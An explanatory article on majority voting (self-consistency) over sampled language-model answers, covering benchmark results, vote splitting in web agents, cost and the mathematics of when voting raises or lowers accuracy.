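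A single random sample is slightly less accurate than greedy decoding, so a vote has to make up that loss. On MultiArith, UL2 scored 10.7% with greedy decoding, 9.5% with one random sample, 12.3% with a vote over ten and 15.0% with a vote over forty. The reported gain from voting can therefore be larger when the baseline is a single random sample than when it is greedy decoding.

Wang and colleagues also compared voting with other ways to use the same number of samples. Picking the chain the model gives the highest probability improved GPT-3 much less than voting did, seemingly because the probabilities carry little information about correctness. PaLM gave nearly the same length-adjusted probability to all its chains, so weighting each vote by this probability barely changed its GSM8K score, from 74.4% to 74.1%.

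For voting to help much, the answers must come from varied reasoning. When the researchers shuffled the worked examples into 40 different orders and took a vote over the 40 greedy answers, LaMDA scored 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% for a vote over 40 sampled chains. When they replaced the worked examples with bare equations, the chains became shorter and more alike, and voting raised LaMDA's score only from 5.0% to 6.5%.

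Voting can make up for a poor prompt. Random numbers in the worked examples lowered LaMDA's greedy score from 17.1% to 14.9%, but voting with the same faulty examples reached 23.4%. With "Let's think step by step" and no examples, voting raised PaLM's score from 43.0% to 69.2%, a larger gain than with worked examples.

A vote also helped on some tasks where reasoning had lowered accuracy. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% when it answered directly, 79.1% with a chain of thought and 86.3% with a vote over chains. This comparison favours reasoning, however, because it used voting only with chains of thought.

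On GSM8K, the model was more often right on questions where more of its sampled chains reached the same answer, so Wang and colleagues suggested using the level of agreement as a measure of confidence.

### Why the most common answer should be correct

Wang and colleagues offered a hypothesis to explain these gains: correct reasoning tends to agree on a final answer more than incorrect reasoning does. The full argument for voting has three premises:

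1. The samples are independent draws from one answer distribution.
2. Chains that reason correctly end in the same answer.
3. Chains that go wrong end in many different answers.

Independence is nearly automatic, because the software generates each chain without access to the others. But *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that a large vote over independent samples settles on the answer the model is more likely to give, even when that answer is wrong. Because the samples all come from the same model, a misconception in the model can appear in most of them.

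Self-consistency relies on correct chains reaching the same answer. This is a safe assumption for a problem with one numerical answer, but less safe for a question that several names or phrasings answer equally well, and it fails for a request such as "write a short story".

Wrong chains often don't scatter across different answers. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three Gemini runs scored 77.4%, below the 78.5% of one ordinary call, because the runs shared misreadings. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on most GPQA Diamond questions for two small models.

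### Matching answers and breaking ties

Option letters and whole numbers are easy to compare. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues used the first number after "The answer is" as the model's answer. Their worked examples had led the model to write that phrase.

Names require more care. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, lists eight answers to one question. Three name Toke Makinwa, once with an accent and once inside a full sentence. Three name Lilly Singh, and two name other people. If a program compares the raw text, "Lilly Singh" wins with two votes, because no other string appears more than once. If the program first removes accents, punctuation and introductory phrases, Makinwa and Singh tie at three votes each.

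For free text, a second model can match the answers. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a model receives all the candidate answers, groups those with the same meaning, counts each group and returns the answer from the largest. This handles paraphrases, but the model may miscount or favour a convincing answer over the most common one.

Votes over a few samples often tie. Common tie-breaking rules are to choose at random among the tied answers or to take the one that appeared first. With two samples, either rule makes the vote exactly as accurate as a single sample, because the vote is correct if both samples are correct and correct half the time if only one is. A vote therefore needs at least three samples to improve on a single sample.

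### How equivalent actions split the vote of a web agent

Matching is hardest when a model acts instead of answering. A web agent is a language model that operates a browser, for example by clicking links and typing into search boxes. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b propose N actions at every step and carried out the most frequent one. They tested it on two benchmarks:

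| Actions sampled per step | WebArena-Lite (165 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

On Online-Mind2Web, where tasks take 17 steps on average, more votes meant fewer completed tasks. Lee and colleagues think the likely cause is vote splitting, in which votes for the same action are divided among different wordings of it.

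Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of typing a suitable search query, spread evenly over four wordings, and a 40% chance of clicking one particular wrong link. A single sample is right 60% of the time, but in a large vote the wrong link gets about 40% of the votes and each wording of the query only about 15%, so the agent almost always clicks the wrong link. Lee and colleagues' system numbers every element on the page, so a click has only one form, while a query or a final message can have many, such as "N/A" and "Not found" for the same answer.

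The remedy is to merge equivalent actions before counting. Lee and colleagues had a language model do this and told it to keep two actions separate when in doubt, because "apple store" and "apple id login" are different searches though both contain "apple".

They tested the remedy on 341 tasks from a third benchmark, GoBrowse. Without merging, the success rate was 83.3% with one sample, 83.3% with 8, 81.8% with 16 and 80.1% with 32. With merging, it was 84.5% with 8 samples and 82.1% with 16. The improvement at 8 samples is about four tasks, and 16 merged samples still did worse than one sample.

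Vote splitting is therefore a problem in principle, but the evidence that it caused the fall from 22.6% to 15.1% is weak. Lee and colleagues describe merging actions as a standard part of their method, and if they also did this on Online-Mind2Web, something else must explain much of the decline. A wrong action may have been the most common choice at a few critical steps. Voting would then make the agent take that action more often, and one such mistake can make the whole task fail.

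An agent can also finish the whole task several times and vote only on the final answers. *Aviary* (2024), a study of agents for scientific work, found that this raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The answers were option letters, so differences in wording could not split the vote. The study left runs that failed or ended without a definite choice out of the vote, so part of the gain may have come from filling in missing answers.

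### The cost of a vote and when to stop

The number of generated tokens grows in proportion to the number of samples. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total number of tokens. On Online-Mind2Web, increasing the number of samples per step from one to twenty raised usage from 169,000 to 3.6 million tokens per task. Wang and colleagues recommended starting with 5 or 10 samples, because most of the gain came from the first few.

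Stopping early saves samples on easy questions. Once the leading answer is ahead by more votes than there are samples left, the result cannot change. With a budget of 40, sampling can stop after 21 identical answers. Methods that accept a small risk of error stop sooner. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) cites Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. A 2024 method cut the number of samples by about 70%, also with little loss.

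### What voting adds to recent models

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared plain voting with returning the highest-scoring response, having a model revise its answer repeatedly, and merging several models' responses. Voting did best on tests of mathematics and science, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Recent models often make few errors, however, which leaves voting little room to improve on a single answer.

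Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 five-option questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. A vote over five answers raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, and the other large models gained between 0.4 and 1.2 points. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 92.8% of the questions.

Ku concludes that resampling does little to correct the errors of strong models, because on the questions they still miss, they usually give the same wrong answer all five times. The counts for GPT-5 are more favourable to voting. The vote corrected 18 of the 28 errors in its first answers and introduced none. But the vote scored only 0.2 points higher than a separate run with a single GPT-5 answer per question, which scored 98.8%. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 gained more, 3.9 and 4.9 points, though voting also made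 many of their correct first answers wrong. For the smaller model, it corrected 98 first answers and spoiled 58.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found a similar contrast, in which going from one sample to eight appeared to help three times as much without reasoning as with it. This is partly because models make fewer errors when they reason. Their remaining errors are also more alike, but the study found only weak evidence that this makes voting less effective.

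Loo's results with Gemini 2.5 are often close to the maximum score too. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Loo calls this a poor return on fifteen times the cost. That is fair for most uses, but the fifteen-sample vote removed four-fifths of the single-sample errors, which could be worth paying for where mistakes have serious consequences.

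The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Loo tested it on 250 questions, so the gain amounts to one question. On MATH-500, its accuracy declined slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo attributes this to stray wrong chains, but in these experiments a model chose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. The decline may reflect the selecting model's difficulty with a long list of solutions.

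Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested four newer models on 100 GSM8K problems:

| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |

The data give little support to Mehta's conclusion that voting helps some models and harms others. Of the eight comparisons between voting and a single sample, only GPT-5.2's gain at five samples is statistically significant, and eight tests would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time even if voting had no effect. Claude's score of 74.3% is impossible on 100 problems, so some of its results are probably missing.

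The single-sample scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5, with only 7 billion parameters, scored about 90% on GSM8K in Pushkin and colleagues' tests. Mehta limited each response to 1,024 tokens and, when no standard answer phrase appeared, took the last number in the text as the answer. If a response was cut off before it finished, an intermediate figure would be recorded instead. If this happened often, some of GPT-5.2's gain came from outvoting misread answers rather than better reasoning.

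Voting brought "modest but consistent gains" on *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), a harder test on which models still make many errors. It has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins, and an agent has to find the right tables and calculate an answer from them. In single runs with the same search tools, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 53.4% correctly, GPT-5.4 51.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.1%. When the researchers ran each agent four times and took the most common answer, the agents with lower single-run scores gained more. Each run of the Claude agent cost about $8 per question, so four runs cost about $32.

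The gains were modest even though these agents still failed on about half of the questions, which left many errors to correct. This is partly because a vote among only four runs often ties. The agents also tended to make the same kinds of mistake. For example, the Treasury often revised its figures in later bulletins, but agents frequently settled on the first plausible number they found. If several runs stop at the same outdated figure, that figure wins the vote.

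## When adding votes raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Adding votes makes the outcome more predictable, but not always more accurate. On a single question, the outcome depends on which answer the model is most likely to give. On a whole test, it also depends on how close in probability the right and wrong answers are on each question.

### A question with two possible answers

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p and generates n independent samples, where n is odd so that the vote cannot tie. The share of correct samples is p on average, with a variance of p(1−p)/n, so it tends to get closer to p as n grows. If p is above 50%, the vote can be wrong only when this share falls short of p by more than p − 1/2. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result about variances, limits how likely that is:

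```
P(the vote is wrong) ≤ p(1−p) / (n · (p − 1/2)²)
```

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a large vote is almost certain to be correct. If p is below 50%, the same argument applies to the wrong answer, so a large vote is almost certain to be wrong. If p is exactly 50%, extra votes don't change the accuracy.

This is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. He concluded that if each voter is right more often than not, larger groups are more reliable and very large groups are almost infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both conclusions as controversial, because on other assumptions a small group can be best, or a huge one can remain fallible. Both outcomes are possible when a language model answers each question on a long test by majority vote.

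Adding votes can change accuracy slowly if p, the probability that a single sample is correct, is close to 50%. At 60%, a majority vote is correct 64.8% of the time with three samples, 75.3% with 11 and about 98% with 101. At 40%, the same numbers of samples give 35.2%, 24.7% and about 2%. At 51%, a vote over 101 samples is correct only about 58% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 10,000 samples.

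If software breaks ties at random on a two-answer question, four samples are no better than three, just as two are no better than one. The same holds for every even number and the odd number just below it. This is because deleting one of four votes at random leaves a clear winner in the lead and turns a two-two tie into a win for either side with equal probability.

### A question with many possible answers

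With more than two possible answers, the correct one wins a large vote whenever it is the most likely answer, even if its probability is well below 50%. A correct answer with a probability of 30% wins if the other 70% is split among seven wrong answers at 10% each, but loses if a single wrong answer has 45%.

The model's accuracy on a single sample therefore does not determine whether voting will raise or lower accuracy. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) proves this by comparing distributions like these two, for a question with three options. In both, the model is right 40% of the time. In the first, it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, while in the second, it gives each of the two wrong answers 30% of the time. With three votes and random tie-breaking, accuracy falls to 35.2% in the first case and rises to 42.4% in the second. The difference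 arises because all three samples can disagree in the second case, which leaves the correct answer a one-in-three chance of being picked. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

If a model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, the correct answer would need just over 1/K of the probability to be the most likely answer on a question with K options, or just over 25% on a four-option test. Real errors are less even, but it is still much easier for the correct answer to be the most common one than to exceed 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 samples from a small Llama model on each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The correct answer made up more than half of the samples on 20% of the problems, but was the most common answer on 45%.

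### How many samples it takes

Being the modal answer guarantees success only in the long run. In a small vote, a less likely answer can win by chance, and this happens more easily when the two leading answers are close. Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu (2023), in *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification*, found a limit on this risk. If the correct answer has probability p and a wrong one has a lower probability q, then after n samples

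```
P(the wrong answer ties or leads) ≤ 2 · exp(−n(√p − √q)²)
```

A short argument gives almost the same result. Let D be the number of votes for the wrong answer minus the number for the correct one. For any number s greater than 1, s^D is at least 1 whenever the wrong answer ties or leads, and it is never negative. The probability of a tie or a wrong lead therefore cannot exceed the average value of s^D. Each sample multiplies s^D by s with probability q, by 1/s with probability p, and otherwise leaves it alone, so its average after n samples is

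```
(1 − p − q + p/s + q·s)^n
```

This is smallest when s = √(p/q), where it equals (1 − (√p − √q)²)^n. That is at most exp(−n(√p − √q)²), so the factor of 2 is unnecessary when comparing two answers.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) uses a simpler bound that depends only on the gap between the two probabilities, exp(−n(p − q)²/2) for each rival. The table shows how many samples each bound requires to push the risk from one rival below 5%, along with a normal approximation of the number that is actually necessary:

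| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap bound | Square-root bound, with the factor of 2 | Approximate true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 150 | 69 | 25 to 30 |
| 30% | 25% | 2,397 | 1,620 | 600 |

Both bounds overstate the number of samples needed, because they must hold for every pair of probabilities. But a narrow lead does require many more samples, and reducing it from 20 points to 5 multiplies the number needed by more than twenty. If there are several strong rivals, the total risk is at most the sum of the risks from each one, which raises the number needed for a guarantee somewhat further.

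The square roots matter because a 5-point lead is easier to detect between rare answers, where most samples go to neither answer and the two counts fluctuate less. The square-root bound requires 176 samples when the two answers appear 6% and 1% of the time, compared with 1,620 when they appear 30% and 25% of the time.

Bay and Yearick suggest a different rule for when to stop sampling, based on how many answers the model effectively chooses among. They calculate this number as 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. The number is a poor guide when the two leading answers have similar probabilities. If those are 30% and 25%, the effective number of answers is below 7, but a reliable vote still needs hundreds of samples.

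The exponential bound also applies when a wrong answer is the most likely one. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that the chance of a correct vote then falls exponentially with the number of samples. If the correct answer has a 30% chance of being sampled and a wrong one 45%, a 100-sample vote has at most a 22% chance of being correct under this bound. The actual chance, as given earlier, is about 4%.

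### From one question to a whole test

On a test with many questions, the accuracy of a vote is the average over the questions. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved that as the number of samples grows, this accuracy converges to

```
(number of questions whose modal answer is correct) / (number of questions)
```

As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions for which the correct answer is the model's most likely answer, assuming no exact ties for first place. This limit depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, and adding votes cannot raise it.

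Voting may therefore not help even if a model's average test score is above 50%. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of yes-or-no questions. If it has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, a majority vote over 101 samples per question scores about 98%. If it instead gets the same 60% of the questions right every time and the rest wrong, voting still scores 60%. Applying the jury theorem to the average score would predict about 98% in both cases, which is wrong for the second.

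Wu and colleagues also proved that the remaining distance to the limit shrinks exponentially as votes are added, but the rate depends on the question with the smallest gap in probability between its two most likely answers. A yes-or-no question that the model gets right 51% of the time takes thousands of samples to settle. Liu shows that if success rates spread smoothly across the 50% mark, the distance can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues consider a fixed, finite test, which always has a smallest gap, and the exponential rate takes over once there are enough votes to settle that question.

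### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

As votes are added, accuracy can rise and then fall instead of moving steadily towards its limit. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 vote on several multiple-choice tests. For one of them, AVeriTeC, the model classified 500 claims as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence or lacking enough evidence. Accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of votes per claim increased from 2 to 1,000. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the pattern.

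Chen and colleagues explained the pattern by separating easy questions, on which majority voting with enough votes gives the right answer, from hard ones, on which it gives a wrong answer. The model answered one easy question correctly 67% of the time. It answered one hard question correctly 34% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. More votes raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the hard ones. Overall accuracy can change direction as votes are added because these gains and losses happen at different rates.

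For two-answer questions, Liu's analysis gives the exact size of each gain or loss. Suppose 2m + 1 votes are already in and two more arrive. They can change the result only if the existing votes are as close as possible, with one side ahead by a single vote, and if both new votes go to the side that is behind. With success rate q, the change in the probability of a correct vote is

```
C(2m+1, m+1) · [q(1−q)]^(m+1) · (2q−1)
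```

where C(2m+1, m+1) counts the orders in which such a one-vote lead can arise. The factor 2q − 1 is positive above 50% and negative below it, so each question moves in one direction only. The factor q(1−q) is largest when q is 50%. Because its power increases with every pair of votes, later votes matter mostly for questions near 50%, while questions far from 50% have already settled.

One of Liu's examples is a test on which the model has a success rate of 80% on 60% of the questions and 30% on the other 40%. The formula gives these accuracies:

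| Votes | Questions at 80% | Questions at 30% | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 63.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 62.4% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 2.6% | 61.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Voting reaches most of its possible gain on the 80% questions before it reaches most of its possible loss on the 30% questions, because 80% is further from 50% than 30% is. Going from one vote to three, the gain on the easier questions is 1.7 times the loss on the harder ones. Each further pair of votes multiplies this ratio by 0.16/0.21, or about 0.76, so it is 1.3 going from three votes to five and just under 1 going from five to seven. Accuracy therefore peaks at five votes and is lower by less than a hundredth of a percentage point at seven. With more votes, it eventually falls back toward 60%, the accuracy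 of a single sample, which costs far less.

The decline requires the hard questions to be closer to 50% than the easy ones. If the easy questions are closer, voting can do the opposite and lower accuracy at first, then raise it. Which of these happens also depends on how many questions of each kind there are. If a share α of the questions has success rate p₁ above 50%, and the rest have p₂ below 50%, then three votes beat one when

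```
α · p₁(1−p₁)(2p₁−1) > (1−α) · p₂(1−p₂)(1−2p₂)
```

Chen and colleagues derived a version of this condition, but their printed theorem reverses the inequality for α. Their simulations support the direction given here. With success rates of 85% and 10%, the inequality requires easy questions to make up at least about 45% of the test. In the simulations, accuracy rose steadily when 60% of the questions were easy, and fell and then rose when 40% were.

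Tests of newer models also show gains and losses that partly cancel, but they use too few votes to reveal a peak in accuracy. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested three-call votes on questions about legal documents. When all three calls used the same request, voting changed four models' accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. When the calls used different conditions, on a separate set of 93 items, Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 0.36 points and a model called Jev lost 1.02. Voting corrected some wrong answers but also overruled correct answers that only one call had given.

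### What a few votes reveal about many

A developer who wants to choose the number of votes can measure accuracy on questions with known answers. This works well for the numbers of votes actually tried, but a trend across small votes can be misleading. Liu constructed five mixtures of two-answer questions that all start at 75%. The formula above gives their accuracies with three and five votes:

| Success rates on the questions | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | Limit |
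|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% on 1/4, 100% on 3/4 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 25% on 1/3, 100% on 2/3 | 75.0% | 71.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| 20% on 5/24, 60% on 5/24, 100% on 14/24 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| 40% on 3/10, 90% on 7/10 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| 51% on 25/49, 100% on 24/49 | 75.0% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 100% |

Someone who stopped at five votes would reject voting in the third mixture, where it eventually gains four points, and recommend more of it in the fourth, where it eventually loses five. In the fifth, voting seems almost useless, although thousands of votes would fix every error. Liu also constructs a mixture in which accuracy changes direction infinitely often as votes are added, though the changes can never add up to more than 50 points.

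Liu proves that if a developer collects J samples on each question, the results determine the accuracy of every odd-sized vote up to J, apart from sampling error. Without further assumptions, they do not in general determine the accuracy of larger votes, and no finite set of vote sizes determines the accuracy approached as the number of votes grows. Testing more questions reduces the sampling error, but only more samples per question can remove this ambiguity.

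Two samples per question are enough to bound the accuracy of a three-sample majority vote. In a companion paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), Liu calculates the bounds from the shares of questions on which both samples are right, both are wrong, or only one is right. In the 80%/30% mixture, these shares are 42%, 22% and 36%. Liu's formulas put the accuracy of three votes between 58.2% and 67.2%, and the true value is 62.4%.

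The same two samples are consistent with a limit anywhere from 24% to 96%. A different test could produce the same shares if the model always got 24% of the questions right and 4% wrong, and had a success rate very close to 50% on the remaining 72%. If that rate is just above 50%, a large enough vote gets all of the remaining questions right, for a score of 96%. If it is just below 50%, a large enough vote gets them all wrong, for a score of 24%.

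The shares also provide a simple test. Three votes are sure to beat one if the two samples disagree on correctness more than twice as often as they are both wrong. The mixture fails this test, at 36% against 44%, even though voting helps there, so failing it means only that two samples cannot determine whether voting helps. Three votes can raise or lower accuracy by at most half the rate of disagreement.

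Liu applied these results to three small models on two yes-or-no tasks, judging whether two questions mean the same thing and whether a sentence answers a question. Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 changed its answer on only about 0.6% of questions in the second task, and Liu could rule out a gain of half a point or more from three or five votes. In two other settings with more randomness, Liu used the paired samples to guarantee gains of at least 0.70 and 0.72 points at 95% confidence. Liu then drew a third sample and measured gains of 3.22 and 4.65 points.

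The number of votes can also change which model looks best. On the sentence task, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama 3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.2 when each answered once, but 1.04 points more accurate after five votes. The high temperature made Phi's individual answers less reliable, but it left more random errors that voting could remove.

Forecasts can still be useful when a developer is willing to assume the curve has a typical shape. Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to AVeriTeC results at six vote sizes between 2 and 100, and it closely matched accuracy at other sizes. Liu's forecasts of five-vote accuracy from two samples were off by 0.22 points on average. But five is close to two, and neither result shows that a forecast would hold for a model with many questions near 50%.

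### Independent samples can share a bias

All of these calculations assume that samples on one question are independent, meaning that once the question and the model's answer distribution are fixed, the outcome of one sample does not change the probabilities for the next. Samples often repeat the same mistake, which is consistent with independence because the distribution can favour a wrong answer.

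Majority voting removes the randomness of sampling but leaves any tendency the model has toward a particular answer. Similarly, if a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high, averaging many readings can remove small, independent random errors, but the average will still be two kilograms too high.

Bay and Yearick checked whether samples were independent by comparing five runs of 256 samples per problem. The success rate on each problem varied between runs only slightly more than chance would produce, and they estimated the correlation between samples within a problem at about 0.0007. The shared errors in their data came almost entirely from the answer distribution.

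Pooling results over a whole test makes samples look correlated. In the 80%/30% mixture, the first sample on a randomly chosen question is right 60% of the time. If it is right, the second sample is right 70% of the time, because the question is probably one of the easier ones. If it is wrong, the second is right 45% of the time. But once we know which kind of question it is, the first sample adds no information about the second. Bay and Yearick found a pooled correlation of about 0.40 in their data, which reflects differences in difficulty between problems.

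Research on human juries draws the same distinction. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the classical theorem requires the truth to be the last common influence on the votes. In a courtroom, however, jurors share a body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, it pulls them all the same way, and a larger jury does not help. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, therefore treats votes as independent only after fixing every common influence on them. For samples from a language model, those influences include the wording of the prompt and everything the model learned in training.

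Changing the prompt or the model can change the answer distribution, which extra samples cannot do. But different models often make the same errors. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about two, independent ones. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) tested several ways of combining answers on questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts. No method consistently beat a single sample, and methods that helped on one benchmark often hurt on another.

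## Why a wrong answer can win the vote

The case for majority voting depends on correct chains of thought agreeing on an answer and faulty ones leading to different answers. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that wrong answers coincide much more often than they would if they were spread evenly.

### How often wrong answers coincide

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi measures scatter with a collision index. This is the probability that two wrong samples on the same question, picked at random, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

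```
C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))
```

With three identical wrong answers and a different fourth one, C = (3·2 + 1·0)/(4·3) = 0.5. C is 1 when all four wrong answers are identical and 0 when all four are different.

Althoubi drew eight samples per question from two sizes of Qwen3, each with its reasoning switched on and off. The benchmarks included AMC, a competition below AIME, and MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam in many subjects. The table shows the average index over questions with at least two wrong samples, next to the value that an even scatter would give:

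| Benchmark | Even scatter | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.001 | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | near 0 | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| MATH-500 | near 0 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.11 | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.33 | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |

Wrong answers match less often when a question isn't multiple choice. But even on AIME, where 999 wrong answers are possible, two wrong samples gave the same answer between 10% and 26% of the time.

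In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had 53 graduate students write their own prompts and draw 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, which produced a published set of 265,000 samples. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this set to study cases where a wrong answer won the vote. Their figures imply that for the full-size GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, the winning wrong answer had about 87% of the votes on average.

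Two simulations of the same votes kept GPT-4.1's success rate on each question but distributed the wrong votes differently. When the wrong votes were spread evenly over the wrong options, the winner got only about 38% of the vote. When they were spread according to the wrong answers in other students' runs of the same question, the winner got about 79%. GPT-4.1 therefore has a stable preference for particular wrong answers on particular questions, which explains most of the agreement.

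On AIME, such preferences explained only 59% to 78% of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 data. Differences between the students' prompts may account for the rest, since a simulation that let preferences vary from run to run more than closed the gap. In five open-weight models given one fixed prompt, question-specific preferences explained nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

### Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike

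Switching reasoning on raised the collision index in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons. Training and model size cannot explain the increase, because each model has the same parameters in both modes. If reasoning had no effect, ten increases out of ten would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. That figure somewhat overstates the certainty, because the comparisons involve only two models answering the same questions. Only six of the ten differences are statistically significant on their own.

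A reasoning model also makes fewer errors, and the remaining ones are on harder questions, where errors might coincide more anyway. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index rose in all nine cases that had enough questions. Althoubi also reports that Qwen3-8B produced 339 different answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to produce different ones.

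More similar errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which a vote is likely to fail. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the model got fewer than half of its samples right on 13.6% of questions with reasoning and 36.9% without, a 2.7-fold reduction. The reduction was smallest on GPQA Diamond, where the share for Qwen3-8B fell from 47.0% to 33.9%.

Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples cut Qwen3-8B's error rate by 31% with reasoning and 32% without. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 29% and 30%. On the other benchmarks, the reductions were less even. Across eight models, including some from the Olmo and Gemma families, voting cut the error rate by 16% for reasoning models and 9% for the others.

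The harm from similar errors should be clearest on questions where only a minority of samples are correct. On those questions, the vote still produced the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for other models. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, because reasoning models are accurate enough that few such questions remain, and each question has only eight samples.

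### Errors that every sample repeats

Voting cannot correct an error when every sample gives the same wrong answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 random samples are all wrong and mean the same thing. They counted such errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Voting can therefore correct a smaller share of the errors that larger models make.

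Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting errors, including semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. For Llama 3.1-8B on the science questions, semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen correct one 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent. Guessing would score 50%. This failure follows largely from the definition, since semantic entropy is low when all samples agree. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more telling because it did not compare samples.

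### How voting can hurt most questions and raise the average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, by Utkarsh Bahuguna, measures how often voting does harm on a hard test. Bahuguna drew 64 samples from each of two small models without trained reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. A question counts as a backfire if a vote over 64 samples is less likely to be correct than a single sample. The average losses and gains in this table follow from the accuracies that Bahuguna reports:

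| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average loss on those questions | about 16 points | about 15 points |
| Average gain on questions where the vote was right | about 33 points | about 44 points |

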